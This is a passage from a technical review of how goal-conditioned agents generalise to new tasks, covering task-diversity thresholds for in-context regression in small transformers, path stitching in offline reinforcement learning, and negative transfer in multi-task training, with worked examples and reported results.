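Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a bound that allows the feature map to be a deep network, as long as each task adds only a linear head. The bound includes the product of the weight limits for all the layers, and for ten layers with a limit of 3 each, this factor alone is about 59,000. The result shows which quantities matter, but an engineer can't use it to decide how many tasks to collect.

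Large policies also break several of the assumptions:

- The proofs assume that one set of features fits every task, including the new one, and that the learner's network can represent it. Nobody can check this in advance for "put the plate on the cabinet".
- They assume that training finds the best possible fit to all the training tasks, whereas real training stops at some approximate solution.
- Du and colleagues require the training inputs to cover the new task's inputs, and their non-linear results assume the same distribution of inputs for every task. A robot with a new goal may soon see things it never saw in training.
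- A head acts only on finished features, but in a vision-language-action model the instruction can affect many layers of the network.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) shows that a deep network's training score can reveal little about its features. In nine matched pairs of networks trained on images, accuracy on the original task differed by an average of only 0.0036, but scores on new tasks with few examples differed by 0.17. The network that did better on one family of new tasks did not always do better on another.

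The proofs also give numbers of tasks that are sufficient, but researchers have had to run experiments to find the point at which a given network starts to generalise, for instance in small transformers. None of the error bounds identifies the goal that a failing agent pursues.

Suppose a robot values each state as a weighted sum of five learned features, and its command supplies the weights. All 1,000 of its training commands gave the fifth feature a weight of zero, so training did not constrain that feature. Then someone commands it to pursue only the fifth. If the robot learned a copy of the first feature as its fifth, it will competently pursue the first, which is default-goal collapse. If it learned random noise, it will move aimlessly, which is incapacity. If the true features and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error of the robot's values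 is 2 in both cases, so even someone who knew the exact error could not tell which had happened.

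## Small transformers on regression tasks, with thresholds in number and spread

Researchers use linear regression to find where a real network starts to handle new tasks, because the problem is small enough to train hundreds of networks on and simple enough that they can calculate what a perfect learner would do. It is also the setting in which they have varied both the number and the spread of training tasks in controlled experiments.

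A task here is a hidden rule that turns a list of numbers x into a single number y:

y = w · x + noise

The list of weights w defines the task and takes the place of the goal. The network is a transformer, the type behind language models, which reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. It reads a series of examples, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, all produced with the same w, and then has to predict the y for a new x. It isn't given w, and its own parameters stay fixed during the test, so it has to work out the rule from the examples. This ability is known as in-context learning.

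Later work builds on the experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Before training, the team drew M tasks from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. Each sequence gave the network up to 16 examples, with 8 numbers in each input x and a noise variance of 0.25. The inputs and noise were new in every sequence, so the network could memorise tasks but not sequences. The held-out tasks were new draws from the same distribution.

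### Two ways to fit the training tasks

The best possible predictor for the training tasks considers only those M tasks. It estimates the weights as

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of training task i on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. A training task that explains the examples well gets a large share pᵢ. The best predictor for all possible tasks is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples by least squares with a slight pull towards zero:

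ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, and y lists their outputs.

Suppose there is a single weight, the two training tasks have weights 1 and 4, and the new task has weight 2. The examples happen to be free of noise:

| Examples seen | Estimate from training tasks only | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | 1.007 | 1.60 |
| also x = 2, y = 4 | 1.000 | 1.90 |

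As evidence for the right task accumulates, the memorising predictor assigns more probability to the wrong one. This is an exact analogue of default-goal collapse, because the predictor carries out a familiar task when the examples call for another. Researchers can test for this fallback by calculating the memorising predictor's answer in advance and checking whether a failing network gives that answer or makes some other error.

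### The threshold in number

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' main network performed like the memorising predictor, doing almost perfectly on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it performed more like ridge regression. They also tested tasks that lay between two training tasks. On these, a network trained on 32 tasks had the same error as the memorising predictor. One trained on 1,024 did better than the memorising predictor but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

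Because the change was gradual, the researchers located the threshold by training on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra data made the network more like the memoriser below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. The switch came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the main 8-layer network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller 4-layer one. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the main network did not affect its threshold. A penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

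The threshold number of training tasks roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ for 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the networks cannot have succeeded by training near every possible task. Even with 32,768 training tasks, the memorising predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new ones. The networks also beat a version of the memorising predictor that allowed for tasks close to the training ones.

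Below the threshold, a network could come close to ridge regression early in training and then drift back to memorising. The small network came closest at a training step that grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, M. Above the threshold, it kept approaching ridge regression even when the team trained it four times as long.

### The threshold in spread

Raventós and colleagues drew training and test tasks from the same distribution. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead restricted the training tasks to one region. They used 10 inputs and gave every w a length of 1, which makes each task a point on a sphere in 10 dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap, the set of points within an angle φ of a fixed centre v, so the cap is half the sphere when φ is 90° and all of it when φ is 180°. At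 test time, they gave the network 50 examples of a task from a band 5° wide at a chosen angle from v.

In the first experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 12 networks, with φ from 15° to 180°. They drew a fresh task from the cap for every training sequence, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited and only the spread varied. Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. From about 120° upwards, the networks did about equally well on all tasks, including those almost opposite to v. When the examples contained noise with a variance of 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°.

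In 10 dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so few possible tasks lie outside it, although the most distant one is 60° from the nearest training task. In 3 dimensions the same cap covers only 75% of the surface, but the transition still came at about 120°, so the angle predicted success better than the share of tasks covered. Changing the network's depth from 2 layers to 10 did not move the transition either.

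The optimal Bayesian estimator for the training distribution cannot produce this result, because it averages over the tasks in the cap, weighted by how well each explains the examples. Every task in the cap satisfies w · v ≥ cos φ, and so does every weighted average of those tasks, but no task outside the cap does. The estimate therefore can't match a task outside the cap, however many examples are given. For a task 175° from v, the nearest task in a 120° cap is 55° away, and predicting with it gives a mean squared error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The networks could do better only because they were not optimal for their training tasks. Even those trained on 45° caps beat the optimal estimator on the far side of the sphere, though they didn't solve the tasks there.

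Knowing the cap helps most when examples are scarce. Ten noise-free examples are enough for least squares to find all ten weights, whichever region the task comes from. Goddard and colleagues found that with fewer examples, networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares on tasks inside the cap, while networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares. A wide cap rules out few tasks, so a network gains little by learning its boundary, which may partly explain why the boundary stopped affecting performance.

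The angle at which the transition occurs depends on the type of task. It was about 135° when the network had to predict a yes-or-no label instead of a number. When the hidden rule was itself a tiny neural network, the angle was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the team drew the rule's parameters.

### Varying both together

Goddard and colleagues then fixed the number of training tasks as well. They combined the 12 angles with ten counts, doubling from 4 to 2,048, and trained each combination four times, which made 480 networks. Counting a normalised error below 0.01 as success, they found three regimes:

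| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Few | fails | fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | succeeds | fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | succeeds | succeeds |

The boundary of the third regime ran diagonally across the grid, so the angle needed depended on the number of tasks. A wide cap with few tasks gave poor results even inside the cap, which suggests the tasks were too thinly scattered. A designer who widens the spread may therefore need to add tasks too.

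In this grid, 2,048 tasks could be enough, whereas the main network of Raventós and colleagues needed at least eight times as many. However, the two teams used different tests of success, and Goddard and colleagues trained on about 7.4 million sequences, compared with 128 million for Raventós and colleagues. Goddard and colleagues describe their networks as converged, but in the earlier experiments a network could generalise for a while and memorise later, so some networks that succeeded in the grid might fail after longer training. The errors outside the cap also don't show whether a failing network used the nearest training task or something else.

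### A model that can be solved exactly

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated how many tasks a much simpler network needs. Linear attention keeps the step in which a transformer compares the items in its input and leaves out most of the rest. In this problem it works roughly as follows:

1. It averages y times x over the examples. With enough examples, this average is close to a multiple of w.
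2. It multiplies the average by a matrix Γ, which it learned in training, to get an estimate of w.
3. It takes the dot product of that estimate with the new x.

A suitable Γ works for every task, but training determines it only in the directions that the training tasks use. Let κ = k/d, the number of training tasks divided by the number of inputs. With no noise, and with both the examples per sequence and the training sequences growing without limit, the extra error on new tasks is

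1 − κ if κ < 1, and 0 if κ > 1

The error is 0.4 for 60 tasks and 100 inputs, where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With a limited number of examples, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ instead of vanishing at once. The memorising predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in d to close the same gap. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations match it, and small nonlinear transformers showed a similar transition at a κ somewhat below 1.

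For 8 inputs, this theory puts the transition at about 8 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues put theirs above 16,000. The thresholds differ mainly because linear attention cannot represent the memorising predictor, so it cannot settle on one familiar task. Eight tasks can be enough for a network to find a general method, but a more flexible network may later stop using it. Lu and colleagues trained their nonlinear transformers on at most 64,000 sequences, far fewer than Raventós and colleagues used.

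Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, extended the linear theory to tasks from separate groups. If half of the training rules use only the first two inputs and the other half use only the next two, the trained model can also learn rules that mix all four, although the chance of drawing such a rule in training was zero. It cannot learn a rule that depends on a fifth input. If the training tasks span q directions and the test tasks are tilted out of that span by an angle θ, the error is q sin²θ plus the noise. The model loses a quarter of the signal at a tilt of 30° and all of it at 90°. A transformer with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, behaved the same way in both tests.

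Linear span, the condition in the proved diversity bounds, cannot explain the threshold at 120°, because even a 15° cap spans all 10 dimensions. The strength of the least-used direction cannot explain it either. A task w and its opposite −w contribute equally to (w · u)², which measures how strongly a task uses direction u, so tasks from half the sphere use every direction as strongly, on average, as tasks from the whole sphere. Yet networks trained on half the sphere did worse on the other half. Kwon and colleagues drew their tasks symmetrically around zero, whereas a cap is lopsided, and a flexible network can exploit that asymmetry.

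How much the training tasks vary in each direction matters when some test tasks depend on directions that are rare in training. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the linear model's error for any mixture of directions in training and testing. A crude version of its measure of mismatch between training and test tasks divides the test variance in each direction by the training variance. If training has a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another, a test variance of 1 counts as 0.56 in the first and 5 in the second. The full measure also accounts for noise and for limited numbers of tasks and examples. Its rank correlation with the errors of a two-layer nonlinear transformer was 0.99.

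In this model, adding training tasks from the same distribution could raise the error when the test tasks lay in directions that were weakly represented in training. Letey and colleagues also found that, with few training tasks, concentrating them in the directions that mattered most could give a lower error than matching the training distribution to the test distribution. This advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew.

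### Why a network generalises and then memorises

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain why a network would generalise even if memorising is optimal for the training tasks. They describe generalising as a stage on the way to memorising. They analysed kernel machines, simpler learners whose internal features stay fixed, and found that these learn in a predictable order. First they predict with the average training task. Then they learn a simple correction based on the examples, and the result is close to ridge regression. Much later, they learn the complicated terms that pull each estimate towards the nearest training task.

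Those later terms depend on how the collection of training tasks differs from a normal distribution. On this account, the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random collection is usually closer to normal. Turnbull and Simon tested this with 3 inputs and only 4 tasks, placed so that they balanced around zero and covered all directions evenly. A network with only its last layer trained solved new tasks almost perfectly, and it had not memorised the four training tasks after a billion training sequences.

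Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks, with 8 inputs, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, as in the original experiments. All the collections of tasks had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. With an ordinary random collection, the network generalised and then began to memorise. When they adjusted the 256 tasks to remove the excess kurtosis, a statistic that compares the tails of a distribution with those of a normal one, the network kept generalising to the end of training. The adjustment requires tasks that are lists of numbers, and nobody knows the equivalent for sentences.

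Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in a different problem. Their network read a sequence of states, each one of ten possible states, and predicted the next. Each task was a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. With fewer than about 94 tables in training, the network went straight to memorising them. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it first learned a method that worked on new tables, then later switched to memorising. They estimated that above 7,000 it would never memorise, by extrapolating from how the time before memorising grew with the number of tables.

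The lower threshold depended on how fast two parts of the network learned relative to each other. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the part that generalises, the threshold roughly doubled. They also located the fallback inside a network that had memorised the training tables. The network condensed each sequence into a summary that identified one of those tables. When they copied the summary of a sequence from table B into the network while it was reading a sequence from table A, it predicted with B's probabilities.

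### Examples in place of a command

In all of these experiments, the network infers its task from examples rather than from a command. The examples contain the information needed to carry out even a new task. With 10 inputs, ten suitable noise-free examples determine w. A command such as "put the plate on the cabinet" helps only a network that has already learned what the words refer to, so how many written instructions an agent needs is a separate question.

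The experiments remove one cause of collapse found in robots, because the inputs x are random and reveal nothing about the task. Without the examples, uncertainty about the task is at its maximum, which is 6 bits for 64 equally likely tasks and 15 bits for 32,768. A network therefore cannot do well without using the examples. The network trained on 64 tasks used them well enough to tell those tasks apart, but it still treated a new task as one of the 64. Similarly, π0.5 sometimes responded to a new instruction in LIBERO-Goal by carrying out a different trained task.

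Gibson and colleagues came closest to testing a command in an experiment where they gave the network the true identity of the current table during training, alongside the sequence. This made memorising faster and raised the lower threshold about tenfold. However, such an identity cannot describe a new task, just as a goal's number in a list cannot.

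## Reaching unseen pairs of start and goal by joining known paths

Unlike regression tasks, the places in a world are connected by paths. Stitching means reaching a goal by joining parts of paths that never appeared together in training. For example, someone who has walked from the station to the library, and on another day from the library to the park, can get from the station to the park without having made that trip before.

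In most of the experiments below, a goal is a state of the world, such as a place, and the agent has met every goal in training. Only the pair of start and goal is new. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) call success on such pairs combinatorial generalisation. This is easier than reaching a goal the agent has never seen.

### Counting pairs and counting steps

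On a line of 100 places, where each move goes one place left or right, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of start and goal, but only 2 × 99 = 198 steps between neighbours. A method that memorises the right move for every pair needs training on all 9,900, while one that joins steps into paths needs only the 198, or 2% as many. This share falls as the line gets longer, reaching 0.2% with 1,000 places.

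These counts assume that the description of a place gives no clue to the route. If the places are numbered in order along the line, a network could learn from a few examples to go right whenever the goal has the higher number, without memorising pairs or combining steps. In a maze, a similar rule of moving towards the goal would often fail, because the first move may need to go in another direction.

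### How values pass from one path to another

Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Kaelbling's update, joins steps automatically. It computes each step's value using the value of the next state, regardless of which recording supplied that next value.

Suppose one recording runs from place 10 to place 14 and another from 14 to 18. The goal is 18, arrival earns 1, and each extra step multiplies the value by 0.9. The second recording gives place 17 a value of 1 and place 14 a value of 0.73. The first recording then extends the values back from 14 to 10, giving place 10 a value of 0.48. The agent can follow rising values from 10 to 18, although neither recording contains the whole trip.

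The same idea applies to distances. If d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g, then for any waypoint w

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

because going through w is one of the available routes. The distance can differ between the two directions, as it does on a one-way street. An algorithm can use the inequality to improve its estimates, by replacing each one with the length of the shortest two-part route:

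d(s, g) ← min over w of [d(s, w) + d(w, g)]

If only the distances between neighbours on the line are known at the start, the first round gives all distances up to 2, the second up to 4, and the seventh up to 128, which covers the whole line.

Goal-conditioned imitation has no such step. It takes a recorded move, picks a later state from the same recording as the goal (a form of hindsight relabelling), and trains the network to copy the move. If the recordings cover the whole line in both directions but none is longer than 4 steps, imitation gets examples for at most 780 of the 9,900 pairs, while temporal-difference learning can work out all of them from the same recordings. Ghugare and colleagues proved that collecting more data does not always help imitation, because some pairs may never occur within one recording, however many recordings there are.

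### Testing imitation on the missing pairs

Researchers had often tested stitching in mazes from a collection called D4RL. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs of start and goal there already appeared together in the training data, so an agent could succeed without stitching. They made new recordings in three mazes, each with two bodies, a rolling ball and a four-legged "ant". Each recording stayed within one region of the maze, and the regions overlapped only slightly. At test time, each task had two to six new pairs that required the agent to travel from one region to another.

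The two imitation methods tested, RvS and the decision transformer, struggled with unseen pairs of start and goal. RvS uses a plain network that takes the current state and the goal as input, while the decision transformer also takes the recent history. In the ball mazes, ten times as much data hardly improved the decision transformer, and extra layers made no difference.

Their remedy creates the missing pairs. It first groups nearby states into 20 to 80 clusters, depending on the size of the maze. For about half of the training examples, it then finds a recording that passes through the goal's cluster and replaces the goal with a later state from that recording. This improved both methods on five of the six tasks. It also improved RvS on all four further tasks where the agent saw only images, and the decision transformer on three of them.

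On the line, one such join would raise the number of pairs with examples from 780 to 1,528, but some of the new examples would be misleading. If a recorded move from place 10 to place 11 is joined to a recording that goes left from 11 to 7, the result is an example of going right to reach 7. Temporal-difference learning can avoid this because it compares the routes and keeps the best. The clusters could also join two places on opposite sides of a wall. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead adds value estimates to imitation, and attributes the limited stitching of an earlier imitation method to their absence.

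### When the command is a score

Some imitation methods take a desired total reward as their command instead of a place. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when this finds the best behaviour. With unlimited data and the right score as the command, they proved that

shortfall from the best possible score ≤ ε (1/α + 3) H²

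Here H is the number of steps in an episode, each worth at most 1 point, and ε is the largest chance that a step has an unexpected result. α is a lower bound on the share of recordings from each start that earned the commanded score. In a fully predictable world ε is 0, so the shortfall is also 0 if α is above 0. But α can be above 0 only if some recording from each start already earned the best score, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the best route exists only as two halves in separate recordings.

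Even when complete examples exist, they may be very rare. In one of the team's constructed worlds, the scores that show which first move is better occur in at most one in 10^(H/2) recordings, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is at most one in 10 billion. Temporal-difference learning needs only enough examples of the individual steps.

Temporal-difference training can become unstable when a network estimates the values from sparse data. With 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, the decision transformer did better than both temporal-difference methods. On a different set of 5,000 expert demonstrations, the temporal-difference methods recovered.

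### What agents do when a join fails

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also built two tests in which a point has to get past a wall to reach a goal. In the easy version, some recordings begin where the point starts and go up the board, while others begin at the left side and go to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the temporal-difference methods. The decision transformer failed completely. Its input includes the point's history, and every recording with that history continued upwards, so it went to the top of the board too.

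The hard version added recordings that went to the right from the agent's start. RvS now failed too, and one of the temporal-difference methods, TD3+BC, struggled. The researchers concluded that RvS had succeeded in the easy version by copying the usual behaviour, not by following its command. That behaviour happened to take the agent to a place where other recordings led to the goal.

Ghugare and colleagues found similar habits in a world with five states and two moves, small enough to check which inputs the network used. They trained ten copies of the decision transformer and tested each on a pair missing from training. Seven failed because they made the move that had always been right for that goal, whatever state they were in. The other three succeeded because they ignored the goal and made the move that had always been right from that start. When the researchers changed the recordings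 so that the right move from the start depended on the goal, all ten failed. An agent can therefore reach a new goal without pursuing it, so a success rate alone can't show whether it pursued the goal.

The seven failures resemble those of the robots that responded to a familiar instruction with the movement paired with it in training, even after the object had moved. In both cases the command affects the agent's behaviour, but the agent doesn't combine the command with what it sees.

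*QHyer* (2026) compares the paths of several methods in one of the D4RL mazes. LSDT, a method related to the decision transformer, set off in the right direction but stopped in the middle corridor, while a temporal-difference method reached the goal. This looks more like an inability to reach the new goal than pursuit of an old one. But it may not be purely a failure of stitching, given what Ghugare and colleagues found about the D4RL test pairs.

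### OGBench and its short recordings

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 85 datasets for agents that learn to reach goals from fixed recordings. In its stitching datasets for mazes, each recording covers at most 4 cells, and the agent may have to join up to eight recordings to reach a goal. In the largest maze, the goal can be 30 cells from the start, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025).

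Park and colleagues tested six methods on five pairs of start and goal per maze, and averaged the results over eight training runs. These are the success rates for the ant:

| Method | Large maze, long recordings | Medium maze, short recordings | Large maze, short recordings | Giant maze, short recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC (imitation) | 24% | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| CRL (values from whole recordings) | 83% | 53% | 11% | 0% |
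| GCIQL (temporal-difference values) | 34% | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| GCIVL (temporal-difference values) | 16% | 44% | 18% | 0% |
| QRL (distances that obey the inequality) | 75% | 59% | 18% | 0% |
| HIQL (GCIVL's values plus subgoals) | 91% | 94% | 67% | 2% |

CRL uses what followed each state in the same recording to estimate how likely that state is to lead to the goal. In the large maze, it did almost as well as HIQL when the recordings were long, but much worse when they were short. We'd expect this if temporal-difference learning helps to join paths.

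But temporal-difference learning alone was not enough. In the medium maze, plain imitation did better than GCIQL and about as well as GCIVL. HIQL learns its values the same way as GCIVL, but one part of its policy picks a nearby subgoal and another chooses the actions to reach it. This raised success in the large maze from 18% to 67%. An agent may therefore have useful values for a distant goal and still choose the wrong moves, perhaps because the values of neighbouring places differ little when the goal is far away.

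The best method also depends on the body the agent controls. When a simple point replaced the ant, QRL reached the goal in 84% of trials in the large maze and 50% in the giant one, where all the other methods scored 0%. QRL had no such advantage with the ant, where the agent also had to control eight joints.

In *MSPR* (2026), HIQL still did best in all five stitching environments tested, averaging 87% when the agent received its exact state and 57% when it saw only images. The paper's new method, which doesn't use subgoals, averaged 61% and 49%.

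Recent work has also made progress on the giant mazes. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the best or near-best results in its comparison for the giant ant and humanoid mazes, though its method does not beat temporal-difference stitching in every case. The method generates subgoals and amplifies the final goal's influence on them, much as counterfactual guidance amplifies the influence of a robot's instruction.

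### From near goals to far ones

Joining paths should also let an agent practise on short trips and then make long ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) proved in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this is possible for an agent that always makes the move that it estimates will leave it closest to the goal, if its estimated distances obey the triangle inequality. If such an agent acts optimally for every pair of states less than some distance c apart, it acts optimally for every pair.

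The proof repeatedly doubles the distance the agent can cover. An agent of this kind makes the same first move for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the best route there. If the goal is up to 2c away, some waypoint on that route is within c of both the start and the goal, and the agent already knows how to make trips that short. The same argument extends the range to 4c, 8c and so on.

In practice, an agent's success rate falls each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues define η as the fraction of that rate the agent keeps after a doubling. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for networks that used an ordinary distance between embeddings and about 0.8 for one designed around the inequality. If η stayed constant, an agent that always succeeded on trips of 12 places would succeed on 51% of trips of 96 places with η = 0.8 and 12.5% with η = 0.5.

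In the next experiment, a simulated ant trained on goals at most 10 metres away and was tested on more distant ones. Every method succeeded less often as the distance grew. In a winding maze and with a humanoid body, the network designed around the inequality again kept more of its success than a standard network did, at distances of up to 50 metres.

The theorem requires the agent to succeed at every nearby goal from every starting state. Myers and colleagues illustrate this requirement with an agent that moves at random. Waypoints make no difference to this agent because it ignores its goal, but it is also poor at reaching nearby goals, so it has no skill to extend to distant ones.

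### Whether larger networks can do without temporal differences

The example of the line assumes that two recordings pass through exactly the same place. This seldom happens when a state includes the position and speed of every joint. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant walking on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in a room, which almost never does. For the fly, even temporal-difference learning depends on a network that gives similar states similar values. A network that does this well might join paths without any temporal-difference update.

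In the test, each agent picked up boxes on a grid and carried them to target squares. Each learned from 500 million of its own moves. Some agents used temporal-difference learning and others used Monte Carlo methods, which learn values only from what happened later in the same episode.

In the first test, the agents practised moving boxes from one quarter of a 6×6 grid to an adjacent quarter, and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the temporal-difference method DQN was almost perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. DQN's success rate fell as the number of boxes grew, reaching 0% with four. The safe solution is to move all the boxes to an adjacent quarter before moving any to the final quarter. Agents sometimes carried one box on to the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement they had never seen in training.

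The second test avoided such unfamiliar arrangements. On a 5×5 grid with three boxes, one box was always on a target during training, so the agent only had to move two. In the test, it had to move all three. DQN did almost as well as in training, but so did most of the Monte Carlo methods. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, probably because it explored poorly.

Enlarging the networks from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of method. Network size mattered more than the choice of method. But Bortkiewicz and colleagues varied network size only in the second test, so they have not shown that a larger network would solve the diagonal task.

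Ghugare and colleagues had found that extra layers didn't help, but their method imitated fixed recordings and learned no values, so the two findings are compatible. The results on distances are harder to reconcile. A network built to obey the inequality did worse on the box tasks than one with an ordinary distance. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the extra structure didn't help there because every trip on the grid takes equally long in both directions.

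### The number of goals each method needs

A method that treats each pair of start and goal separately needs a number of training examples that grows with the square of the number of places. A method that composes steps needs a number that grows with the number of steps, which on a line or in a maze is roughly proportional to the number of places. Imitation with artificial joins falls in between, because each join only extends the distance imitation can cover. A designer who switches from imitation to a method that composes steps may therefore need far fewer pairs, but the agent still has to see every place and the steps that lead to it.

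How well the data cover those steps can matter more than how skilled the recorded behavior is. When Park and colleagues removed the random noise from expert recordings of a robot arm moving a cube, success fell from 99% to 6%. Expert recordings without noise show few of the states that an agent reaches after a small mistake.

In large worlds, training data can't cover even all the single steps. One OGBench task asks a robot arm to turn a grid of 24 lights into a given pattern, where each press also switches the neighbouring lights. There are about 280 trillion pairs of start and goal patterns, and about 400 million combinations of a pattern and a press. The best of the six methods succeeded in 95% of trials with 9 lights but only 12% with 24. To do better with a realistic amount of data, an agent would have to learn what a press does in patterns it has never seen, as well as how to combine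 presses.

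## When adding more tasks to one network makes it worse

Training on more goals can help an agent with new ones, but a single network has to learn them all with the same parameters, and practice on one task sometimes makes it worse at another. Researchers call this negative transfer. For years it was bad enough that many teams trained a separate network for each task and then trained one more to copy them all.

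Average success rates can be misleading evidence of negative transfer. An agent may succeed less often across 50 tasks than across 10 because the other 40 are harder, so a fair test compares success on the same 10 tasks after training with and without the rest. It should also report trained and held-out tasks separately, since a change that improves success on one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

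In most of the experiments below, a task is a whole video game or a job for a particular robot body. These are multi-task problems under Colas and colleagues' distinction, because the environment changes along with the goal.

### Tasks that pull the parameters in different directions

For each task, training computes a gradient, and a small change to the parameters in the opposite direction improves the network on that task fastest. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients g₁ and g₂ as conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90°, which means that g₁ · g₂ is negative.

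Suppose a network has two parameters, and the directions that improve tasks 1 and 2 fastest are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Ordinary training adds the two and moves along (−1, 1). A small step in direction d improves task i in proportion to gᵢ · d. Here g₁ · d = −1, so task 1 gets worse.

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

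g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The sum is now (0.2, 1.4), which improves both tasks:

| Update | Direction | Gain on task 1 | Gain on task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

PCGrad protects task 1, but its total gain is smaller. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict between gradients is not harmful in itself, because the ordinary sum is still the right direction for the average task. They expect harm when two other conditions are also present. One gradient must be much longer than the other, so that it dominates the sum. The loss must also curve sharply, so that a step helps the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than expected from the slopes alone. They proved that under these conditions a large enough step with PCGrad gives a lower total loss than an ordinary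 one. The theorem requires gradients more directly opposed than the two in this example.

They report gains of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. But *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. With more than two tasks, it also relies on projecting in a random order, which suggests that the "conflicting" part of a gradient isn't always the part to remove. Kurin and colleagues (2022) later found that such methods do not significantly outperform ordinary training with good regularisation (penalties and similar methods that constrain a network's parameters).

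### Games with large scores

A task can also dominate because its rewards are larger. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, using 57 Atari games whose scores differ enormously in scale. In their learning algorithm, the size of each update is proportional to the returns (the total rewards), so high-scoring games change the shared network most.

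The usual fix was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. This changes the goal, since an agent with clipped rewards learns to score often rather than to score highly. Clipping also leaves an imbalance between games that give rewards constantly and games that give them rarely.

PopArt instead keeps a running mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the returns in each game, and trains on

(return − μᵢ) / σᵢ

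Suppose returns average 10,000 in one game and 10 in another, with standard deviations of 2,000 and 2. Returns of 12,000 in the first game and 12 in the second are each one standard deviation above average, so both normalise to 1. When a game's mean μᵢ or standard deviation σᵢ changes, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predicted returns stay the same.

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Normalisation raised one network's median score across the 57 games from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% without clipping. The 0.3% median means that the unnormalised agent had learned almost nothing in at least half of the games, so the way the loss was scaled accounted for most of the failure.

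Hessel and colleagues hardly tested their agent on new tasks. On a second benchmark of 30 three-dimensional levels, PopArt scored 73.5% in training and 72.8% in testing, but only two of the levels had held-out versions. The agent also received no instructions and had to work out the task from what it saw, which is easy in Atari because the screen shows which game is running. Goal ambiguity is therefore close to zero, and an agent could master all 57 games without learning to follow an instruction.

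### Learning many games from recordings

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on recordings of 41 Atari games and held out five others. Like the decision transformers in the previous section, theirs predicts actions from recent history and a desired score. It picks that score itself, favouring high scores that it predicts are plausible. They reduced rewards to −1, 0 or 1 and trained the network to predict the next item in each recording, so no game could dominate through large scores.

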